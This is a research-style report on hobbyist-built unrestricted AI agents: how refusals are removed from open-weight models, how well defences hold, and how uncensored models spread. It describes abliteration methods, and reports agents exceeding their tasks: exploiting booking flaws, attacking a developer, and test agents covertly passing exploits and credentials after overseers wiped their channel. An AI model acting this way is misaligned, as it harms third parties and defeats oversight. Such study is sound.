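# Deliberately unrestricted AI agents built from open-weight models and hobbyist scaffolds

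## What unrestricted agents are and how to judge their persistence

An unrestricted agent is an AI agent whose builder has deliberately removed its refusals, the limits on its goals or human supervision. A hobbyist can assemble one at home from parts that others have published for free. Writers on AI risk disagree about how such agents behave. Some expect them to pursue destructive aims for long periods, while others see programs that get stuck in loops, drift off task and break down.

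To build a simple unrestricted agent, a hobbyist downloads a language model that someone else has already modified so that it no longer tends to refuse requests. A free program called a scaffold connects the model to the computer's files, a web browser and a messaging account. The hobbyist writes a one-line goal, such as making a certain social media account as widely read as possible, and leaves the computer running unattended.

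Each part is ordinary on its own. OpenClaw, the best-known scaffold for hobbyists, came out in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes actions proactively, according to Krebs on Security (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenClaw and its derivatives the fastest-growing open source projects in history. Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a reporter's account of installing the program, describes a set-up in which the user enters a name, a personality and a "vibe", and reports that many users run it on Mac minis that they leave on around the clock. Those machines sold out as hobbyists looked for dedicated hardware, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Unlike the unrestricted build, the reporter's installation used Claude, a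 commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with its refusals intact.

### Models, refusals and scaffolds

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, and users send requests to those servers. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can still change it, limit access to it, take it offline and monitor its use after release. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Once someone has saved a copy, the developer cannot change that copy, limit access to it, take it offline or monitor its use.

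Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. A hobbyist's model may be further behind. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed altered models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found that 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the size that fits most easily on laptops and consumer graphics cards. Small models are generally weaker than large ones of the same generation, and the largest open-weight models need hardware that most people would have to rent.

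After the main training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Among other things, this teaches the model to decline certain requests. Researchers call this trained habit refusal. The barest refusals are stock sentences. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models decline, collected 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 72% of them were worded "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary the wording more and tend to give reasons.

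Because the habit of refusing lies in the model's parameters, anyone who holds the parameters can change it. 10a Labs define "uncensoring" as the intentional removal of this trained behaviour, which is different from switching off a separate filter around the model. Further fine-tuning can remove it, and so can abliteration, which edits the parameters directly instead of retraining the model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, uses a wider definition that covers any model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, including models that never had any. The narrower definition suits unrestricted agents better because it covers only deliberate changes. Under that definition, an uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it seldom refuses.

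A model alone only returns text. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* used AutoGPT, an early scaffold, to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot answers one prompt and waits for the next. With AutoGPT, the user supplied only a high-level goal, and the model wrote a plan and worked through it step by step. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport reduces the design to a loop of "Ask → Act → Report", in which the program prompts the model for an action, carries it out, reports the result and prompts it again. Modern scaffolds add more to this loop. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents, lists persistent memory, tools, scheduling and messaging channels. Some scaffolds also use a persona file, a text file given to the model at the start of each session that describes the agent's identity and goals.

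Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls the scaffold a "harness" and notes that it contains controls and guardrails. The surrounding program may therefore still restrict a model without refusals. These restrictions do little to stop a hobbyist who runs an open-source scaffold, because the hobbyist can rewrite it.

### Three limits a builder can lift

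Besides removing a model's refusals, a builder can change the agent's goal and who supervises it. Ordinary tasks have built-in limits, such as a booking task that ends once the booking is made. A builder can remove such limits by giving the agent a goal that harms other people or one that has no end point. The developer whose servers run the model and the person at the keyboard can both supervise an agent. Running an open-weight model at home ends the developer's supervision, whether or not the builder cares about that, and leaving the machine unattended ends the person's.

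Real cases often lift only one or two of these limits. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that were built around uncensored models. The largest group, 37% of the total, was general-purpose chatbots. These chatbots no longer refuse requests, but they have no standing goal, and their users normally read each answer before asking for the next.

A case from Australia had nearly the opposite pattern. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The agent came across a security flaw and used it to reserve places for him months further ahead than the system was meant to allow. He then asked for a better position on a waiting list. The agent discovered that one user could cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger. The scaffold was OpenClaw, according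 to Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The headline of TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* names Claude as the model, so the refusals were presumably in place. The goal was also harmless, and only supervision was loose, though the owner was still giving the instructions. An agent evidently doesn't need an uncensored model to cause harm. Axios finds the same pattern of people setting the objective and agents improvising the means across dozens of AI breaches.

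The blogger Shrivu Shankar came closer to a full build in September 2026. *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026) describes how he ran three abliterated models from Hugging Face on rented cloud hardware and told about 100 agents to break into one of his own online accounts. In five hours they got into three accounts through flaws in his old side projects and two more through passwords, but they did not reach his email, password manager or bank. The models' refusals had been removed and the goal was aggressive, but Shankar monitored the runs live, with another model flagging agents that looked risky or stuck.

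Shankar's experiment also shows that removing a model's refusals lets it accept an aggressive goal but does little by itself to make it aggressive. Even the abliterated models were too cautious and passive for the task at first, and he had to reword the goal to get more intrusive behaviour.

### Why persistence matters

Many arguments about AI takeover, or about conflict between AI systems and people, assume a coherent agent that holds to a long-term aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) examines scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. These scenarios would likely require a system to work autonomously for long periods, carry out complex, multi-step plans and keep running despite attempts to shut it down. An agent that loses its aim overnight can still do damage before then,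 but it cannot build up the money, access or copies of itself that a takeover would need.

Critics answer that ordinary language models are not like this. Newport describes only a loop that prompts a language model for plans, and considers it negligence by the people in charge to let that loop run for days with hacking tools and no monitoring. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly objects in Scientific American to saying an AI has gone rogue when it was told to hack: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Bengio and colleagues gave the critics empirical support in February 2026, when they wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

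Defenders of the takeover arguments reply that somebody will build an agent with long-term aims, so such aims need not arise by accident. The Center for AI Safety made this reply in a 2023 newsletter about ChaosGPT, an agent that was instructed to "destroy humanity" and that ran some web searches and posted a tweet. The Center argued that if AI systems can one day cause severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask". Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control. They mention malice, the belief that less human control would be good, and emotional attachment to AI systems as possible motives. They consider it very uncertain how common such people are and whether those people could direct future systems to this end.

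The defenders' reply is more convincing about motive than about ability. Bengio and colleagues say a loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. A deliberate builder can supply much of the harmful propensity by writing the goal and choosing a model that will accept it, and can grant access to whatever the builder controls. But writing a harmful goal does not make the model more capable, so a model that loses track of a harmless task after a few hours will also lose track of a harmful one.

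So the dispute depends on what agents can sustain, which has been changing quickly. Researchers often express this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability. Bengio and colleagues report that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Events in the summer of 2026 made part of their February assessment out of date. Axios reports that agents in OpenAI's testing infrastructure discovered they could leave messages for later agents, and used this to swap exploits and credentials. Staff responding to a server outage wiped the messages without knowing they existed. Within two days the agents had found another channel and resumed, and they eventually broke into Hugging Face. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels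 of agency and intelligence.

The incident involved a leading company's models running on its own hardware, so it is poor evidence about hobbyists. But it does show that the best systems can now recover from a serious setback. If the lag of 3 to 12 months holds for this ability, open-weight models could match it within about a year, at least for people who can pay for the computing power. Newport's complaint about missing supervision is not very reassuring, because a hobbyist may leave an agent unsupervised on purpose.

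### A five-part test

A persistent optimizer is an agent that keeps one goal over long periods, works around obstacles and makes measurable progress without prompting. To count as one, an agent has to meet five conditions:

1. It keeps its goal from one session to the next.
2. It recovers from obstacles instead of stopping or repeating the step that failed.
3. It changes its means without changing its end.
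4. It continues without prompting.
5. It makes progress that someone else can measure.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the scaffold starts a new session or condenses an old one, the model must receive the goal again to keep pursuing it. Shankar had the agents save their instructions to a file for this reason. The file is a fair aid because the test applies to the whole agent, not just the model. Goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long run, can still occur because a model can have the goal in its current text and still work on something else.

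OpenAI's agents met the condition about obstacles when they rebuilt their message board. The gym agent was still trying to get its owner a place in the class when it tried a new method, cancelling a stranger's booking. Other cases are harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* describes an agent that offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After the volunteer developer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published an attack on him, then later backtracked and apologized. The attack may have been a new way to get the code accepted, or the agent may have dropped that goal and started a quarrel instead.

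A fresh instruction counts as prompting, but a timer that wakes the agent every hour does not, since the builder sets it once and adds nothing afterwards. Axios also reports a case between the two, in which Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematics problem after 650 failed ideas. The person overseeing the work said he had mostly contributed encouragement such as "keep going". That is very close to unprompted work, although it doesn't show whether Claude would have continued without the encouragement.

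Evaluators need to measure an agent's progress independently of its own account. Shankar's agents claimed to have found six software vulnerabilities, but inspection showed that only three had led to any progress. A five-hour run is long enough to observe an agent recovering from obstacles, but far too short to show whether it would keep its goal for a month.

An agent can take many actions and still fail the test, so the number of actions is weak evidence of persistence. A noisy agent's actions vary, loop or wander so much that it makes little progress, though it can still be a nuisance or worse. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer, used OpenClaw for a daily news digest. After Boyd gave it access to his messages, it sent more than 500 to him and his wife and spammed random contacts, which served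 no goal.

Unlike both of these, an obedient tool does harm only while someone directs it, though it may be highly effective. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the GitHub applications, 411 in all, as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware. A program that writes malware on request is a tool in this sense, however dangerous the malware. Its harm ends when the person directing it gives up or the police intervene. A persistent optimizer would carry on after its builder had lost interest, and stopping it would require finding the machine it runs on. The same agent can also belong to different classes at different timescales, working as a capable tool for an hour under supervision but turning noisy over a week alone.

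## Removing refusals from open-weight models

An unrestricted agent needs a model that will accept its goal, usually one that the hobbyist or someone else has altered. The alteration is permanent, unlike a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to trick an unaltered model into complying. A jailbreak has to work again in every conversation, and the company hosting the model can learn to block it.

### How people alter a model

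The earliest uncensored models, from 2023, were made by fine-tuning a model on example conversations in which the assistant answers every request. The model learns to imitate the examples and seldom declines. This costs very little compared with the original training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used 2024 technology to strip most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Fine-tuning is cheap because the attacker has little to teach the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that models already learn a lot of harmful knowledge in their main training, so an attacker's fine-tuning often just removes refusals.

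Merging combines the parameters of two or more related models into one, for example by averaging them, without further training. A hobbyist might merge an uncensored model with a more capable one, hoping to get both compliance and skill. The most compliant of the 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested was a merge, and it refused less often than one of the uncensored models used to make it.

Abliteration grew out of research into how models refuse requests. As a model processes a request, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average position for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to find a "refusal direction". When they cancelled the activity along this direction,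 chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. When they added activity along it, the models refused even harmless instructions. Abliteration makes the cancellation permanent by editing the model's parameters so that it produces much less activity along that direction. Free tools now automate the process.

Later research found that the single refusal direction described in 2024 is a good approximation for some model families but incomplete for others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including ones where the model lacks an ability or the question is too vague. Each set had its own direction. Steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused, but removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model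 Knows* (2026) applied the same single-direction edit to three models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo and from 100% to zero in Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama.

### Compliance before and after

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified and five unmodified models, all available for the public to download, on 50 unsafe prompts about subjects such as election disinformation, fraud and evading regulations. Nearly all the prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak tricks. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average and the modified models with 80.0%, counting partial answers as compliance. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the responses, and its scores matched Sokhansanj's own judgment on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

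Model size made no consistent difference, which matters for people with modest hardware. A model of about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones. The type of request mattered more. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost zero to more than 75%, while compliance with requests for biased content rose the least.

Some of the 20 modified models were not built from the five unmodified ones, so part of the gap may come from differences between the underlying models. One unmodified model, a DeepSeek version of Qwen, complied with 39% of the prompts. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026) avoided this problem by testing the same five models before and after abliteration, with 110 harmful prompts. Compliance rose from 5.8% to 98.0%. Orr works for Alice, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, but other results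 are close to 98.0%. In a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse, two models deliberately stripped of refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The same benchmark suggests that refusals are a weak barrier even before anyone removes them. The 27 models in the pilot refused outright in only 57% of nearly 2,500 responses, and in another 15% they warned about the danger but still supplied the content. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The benefit to a builder of removing refusals therefore depends on the request and its wording.

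Refusals also tend to weaken when a model can use tools. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) tested 28 harmful requests on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The models refused all 28 when asked in a chat, but the 70-billion-parameter version refused seven and completed 18 when given tools. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, it completed 26.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) finds a similar weakness in models that handle images as well as text. The paper attributes this partly to the accumulating results of tool calls, which make the original harmful request less prominent. Showing the model the request again before its final answer restored some of the lost refusals.

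*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on unrestricted agents. It reports results on AgentHarm, a test that gives a model simulated tools and asks it to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. The test scores whether the model refuses and how much of each task it completes. Removing the refusal direction from models in four open-weight families cut their refusal rates from 29–85% to 0–3%. Harmful task completion reached 73% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

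Siu and colleagues also tested resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or file that the agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Three of the four model families kept their resistance after the edit. So an agent that accepts any goal from its builder will not necessarily accept a new one from a stranger, which makes it slightly more likely to keep pursuing its original goal. But AgentHarm tasks are short, so a high score shows that a model can carry a harmful job through several steps but is little evidence of whether it would still be working on that job a week later.

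### What removal costs in ability

Editing a model's parameters to remove refusals usually does little damage to its general knowledge, which matters because a badly damaged model would make a poor agent. One abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with about 216,000 downloads, scored 83.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, compared with 84.4% for the original. The difference may be noise.

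The same model's score fell more on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. It dropped from 40.3% to 34.5% under one scoring method and from 58.3% to 51.4% under another. The edit may have made the model more likely to agree with popular beliefs, or the test's questions may be similar to topics that models refuse. The uploader describes the edit as crude, so a more careful one might lower scores less.

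In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) measured the effect on capability more broadly, using 42 edited models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. The average change per model ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. A variant of one method, which Young tried as a control, did far more harm. It lowered the average score of Google's Gemma-4-31B by 21.4 points and its score on one coding test by 53 points. A hobbyist who downloads a poor edit could end up with a model that agrees to write code but no longer does it well.

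Abliteration can also change decisions unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared models over 21,600 decisions under uncertainty, each a weekly up-or-down call, and found that the edit shifted them. Young cites a finding that edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had drawn no refusals. Undue optimism could matter in an unsupervised agent, which has to judge for itself whether a plan is working.

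All of these tests use short tasks. On present evidence, removing refusals leaves most of a model's ability intact on such tasks. The effect on long tasks is much less certain, because small losses in ability at each step could compound over hundreds of steps, and short tests would not detect this.

### Whether newer models resist

Refusals might become harder to remove as developers improve their training. The creator of a newer removal method reports that ordinary abliteration increasingly fails on the latest models. Young tested this by applying several kinds of edit to five pairs of older and newer models, with the same prompts, nominal search effort and cap on one measure of how far the edit changed a model's behaviour. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused.

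The table gives refusal rates from Young's results before editing and after whichever edit left the fewest refusals.

| Older and newer model | Older, before | Older, after | Newer, before | Newer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
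| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 18.0% |

The newer Qwen and OLMo models kept somewhat more of their refusals than the older ones, while the newer Gemma lost nearly all of them. The editing method often mattered more than the model's age. One kind of edit left the older OLMo refusing 3.6% of prompts and the newer one refusing 65.0%, but a different kind reduced the newer one's rate to 10.8%. Repeating the process on the smallest pair changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 percentage points, so several of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

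Young also tested altered models that other people had already published, and some refused even less. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, against 14.0% for Young's best edit, and a public version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%. Their average ability stayed within a point of the originals. Any extra resistance in the newer models did not prevent people from removing almost all their refusals.

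However, a second automatic judge rated as harmful only about three quarters of the answers that Young counted as non-refusals. The rest were presumably harmless, evasive or too poor to count, so a low refusal rate overstates how often an altered model provides what a malicious user wants.

### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers try to make models resistant to refusal removal before release. Kuo and colleagues examined two such defences. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM trains the model so that any adjustment towards harmful answers also degrades its general performance, which leaves the attacker with a broken model.

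SEAM and TAR both defend against attackers who fine-tune the model, but abliteration removes refusals without fine-tuning. On the BeaverTails benchmark, abliteration raised the rate of harmful answers from 13% to 85% in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and no special defence. With SEAM, the rate rose from 2% to 73%. TAR held up better on BeaverTails, where the rate rose from 5% to 26%, but on another benchmark, AdvBench, it rose from 4% to 62%.

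These figures are a worst case, because Kuo and colleagues edited the model in up to 96 ways and counted an attack on a prompt as successful if any of the edits produced a harmful answer. A hobbyist normally runs just one altered model. When the researchers used a single edit, chosen through a separate trial, SEAM still failed on 58% of the prompts in BeaverTails and 84% of those in AdvBench, but only 8% of those in HarmBench. They then added resistance to abliteration to the training itself, which reduced the attacks' success by only 10% to 20%.

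Young reviews several defences designed specifically against abliteration, which have better reported results. One trains a model to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more words and limits the drop in refusals to at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. Another, which plants decoy directions to misdirect the editing tool, cut one attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 88.7% to 18%. A third trains the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests, on the assumption that attackers will remove its refusals.

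Young warns that defences based on hiding a refusal direction may lose their value against newer edits that don't depend on finding one. Small changes to an attack have also broken defences previously claimed to be durable. These measures protect only models whose developers adopt them, so the open-weight models that people have already saved remain exposed, and those would still be good enough for many purposes even if every future release resisted tampering.

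### Compliance, competence and goals

Removing refusals widens the range of goals that a model will accept, but it does not give the model a goal or teach it new knowledge or skills. An altered model can do more harm in practice because it can apply the abilities it already had to tasks it would previously have refused.

Two results in Young's review illustrate the difference between agreeing to a request and being able to carry it out. In one, removing a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model's score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, abliterated coding models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but how often they succeeded depended on the model's size.

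*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested four ordinary models and uncensored or abliterated versions of them on 30 small security tasks, using the same scaffold for all. The uncensored Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of runs and the ordinary one in 0.7%. Whoever produced the uncensored Gemma models may have changed more than refusals, since the ordinary model had not visibly refused anything and the uncensored models also did better on ordinary coding tasks. In the other families, the altered models did worse. The altered Qwen scored 2.0% against 5.3% for the original, and the altered Llama could not use the tools properly. None of the models solved the hardest tasks.

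Making a model more capable takes separate training from removing its refusals. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) treats training against refusals as one of two types of malicious fine-tuning. To improve the model's hacking ability, the team also trained it on security puzzles in a setting where it could write and run code. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026) reports that even then, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Open-weight models have improved since, but a hobbyist still gets most of that improvement from the developers who release them and hardly any from removing refusals.

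The evidence on goals is less direct but supports the same conclusion. After the edits in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still identify moral content perfectly, so the models evidently still represented it even where they no longer refused. Such a model waits for instructions much as it did before, like Shankar's agents, which were passive at first.

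Fine-tuning can do more than remove refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The training data contained nothing about the model's values, yet the model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original model. The effect also appeared in an open-weight Qwen model.

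Betley and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had learned to comply with harmful requests. It accepted such requests more readily than the model trained on insecure code, but was much less likely to volunteer hostile views. Training a model to refuse less therefore doesn't necessarily make it hostile, and a person who wants a model with harmful inclinations has to train for something else. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a hobbyist could do this. They fine-tuned open-weight models on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, and got up to 40% misaligned answers. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is small enough to run on almost any computer.

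Still, a model can be hostile without having a consistent goal. It might recommend a dangerous drug in one conversation and praise dictators in the next. If it controlled an agent, it might choose harmful aims that its builder never wrote down, and different ones each time. That would make it more dangerous than an ordinary uncensored model, and possibly easier to notice.

Researchers have come closer to training a model to pursue a fixed objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated scoring systems used in AI training would reward, and to conceal this. Others later reproduced the result in Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. The objective affected the model's responses to many kinds of request, so it was more than a single learned response. But it shaped how the model answered people, and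 would not make it start a project and keep working on it for weeks.

People can also train a backdoor into a model, so that it acts normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the backdoor's maker intended. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, raise the possibility that someone could add a backdoor to an abliterated model before sharing it. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by adjusting the models' internal activity. Their main method did no better than adjustments in random directions. A method based on the trigger worked better, but a person who had downloaded the model would not know the trigger. A hobbyist could therefore end up running an agent with lasting behaviour that somebody else had chosen, though the behaviour would be a response to a trigger and not a goal that the agent pursues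 by itself.

None of this work shows an open-weight model pursuing a trained-in goal over long periods without instructions. Most builders have little reason to train a goal into a model, because they can write one into a persona file in a few minutes and change it later without retraining.

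## Who makes the modified models and what they are used for

Hobbyists seldom have to make their own uncensored models, because other people give thousands of them away, mostly on the sharing site Hugging Face. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. That is about 0.2% of the site's total, which *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) puts at more than 3 million.

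### From producer to application

10a Labs traced how uncensored models spread, using material published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face, and 1,643 applications on GitHub.

At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of these accounts published only one. Producing an original required some knowledge of how language models work internally until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to a single command. Production then rose from an average of about 89 originals a month to about 338.

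The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. The other roughly 150 a month have no recorded link to it, and that number alone is well above the earlier rate. Either production by other methods also grew, or some people used the tool without mentioning it. The second explanation is plausible because 21% of the originals don't state a method.

The original version of a modified model is often too large for a home computer. Repackagers compress it, usually by storing each parameter less precisely, and upload the result in formats that suit laptops and consumer graphics cards. They are mostly different people from the producers, only 24% of whom also publish compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest takes public requests for models to convert and has automated part of the work. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and does not specialize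 in uncensored ones.

Developers then build the models into programs. The number of new applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began several months before the one-command tool appeared, so a larger supply of models cannot have started it. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs models with little set-up and has its own online library. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of uncensored models that is easy to get through Ollama.

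Companies use the same channels as hobbyists. One commercial AI service commissioned a model from the creator of that family, and volunteers then repackaged it 73 times.

### Takedowns and hosting policy

Deleting an original leaves its copies in place, because they belong to other accounts and some are on other sites. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. Without one producer, whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, the average is about 1.9. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 33% of its uncensored models on at least one of five other hosting sites.

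Because a few accounts do much of the repackaging, Hugging Face could remove about half the compressed copies that 10a Labs found there by closing three accounts, at least until somebody uploaded the copies again. The second-largest of the three disappeared from the site, along with its models, after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account. It writes that the account's 936 uncensored copies still exist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of them do.

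Users can also organize to keep banned models available. Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users worked together to save the models by uploading them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Hobbyists who download uncensored models from strangers risk installing malware. In November 2026, a researcher found five models on Hugging Face with malicious content, including two advertised as uncensored that hid a program for taking over Windows computers. Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still available through Ollama (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

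Hugging Face does not ban uncensored models as such. Stokel-Walker explains that its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and that people can remove a model's safeguards for other purposes. Under the terms archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company may remove content and suspend or terminate accounts. It relies heavily on users to report violations. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion, so the uploader can see the complaint.

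Hugging Face's enforcement looks inconsistent from the outside. In early October 2026 it removed an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model, which the uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, and that other people's models marketed for hacking were also still available. The makers of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

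*Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives a more favourable impression of enforcement, but it appears to misread a content warning when it reports that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of the uncensored models as policy violations. The flag is "Not For All Audiences", which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a tag that helps people avoid violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. It doesn't mean that the company has found a violation.

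### What the applications do

After general-purpose chatbots, the largest groups of GitHub applications in the 10a Labs study are cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs, at 16% each. Another 92 applications offer sexual role-play or storytelling, and nine are dedicated malware generators. Most of the applications have few stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. The whole collection has about 11,600, or roughly seven per application.

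10a Labs labeled a quarter of the applications "explicitly malicious", a category that covers crimes such as hacking as well as any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called all the others ambiguous, although many of the chatbots and document programs may be harmless.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* studied the same subject earlier and reached a very different figure.

| | 10a Labs | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
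|---|---|---|
| Model data up to | Early March 2026 | July 2025 |
| GitHub applications found | 1,643 | 229 |
| Classed as malicious | 411 (25%) | 14 (6%) |
| Who classified them | One language model, without human checking | Two security professionals |

All 14 malicious applications in the earlier study were for sexual role-play or storytelling. None was for hacking, even though the reviewers had a category for it.

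The two studies searched differently, which probably explains part of the gap. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models. 10a Labs also searched for terms describing applications, which could have turned up more programs that advertise themselves as hacking tools. Developers may also have built more such programs in the months between the studies. 10a Labs did not measure its language model's error rate, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

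Their total could be too high or too low. It includes applications that merely recommend an uncensored model. But it leaves out private projects and those on the Chinese code-sharing site Gitee, and it may miss others because GitHub shows at most 1,000 results for any search.

Hacking uses are easier to find outside GitHub. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 web services that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one kind of service. It also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Most advertised applications. In the rest, experienced users taught others to build their own instead of paying for a criminal service. The programs they taught people to build answer requests, so a person has to direct them.

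### Builders' and users' reasons

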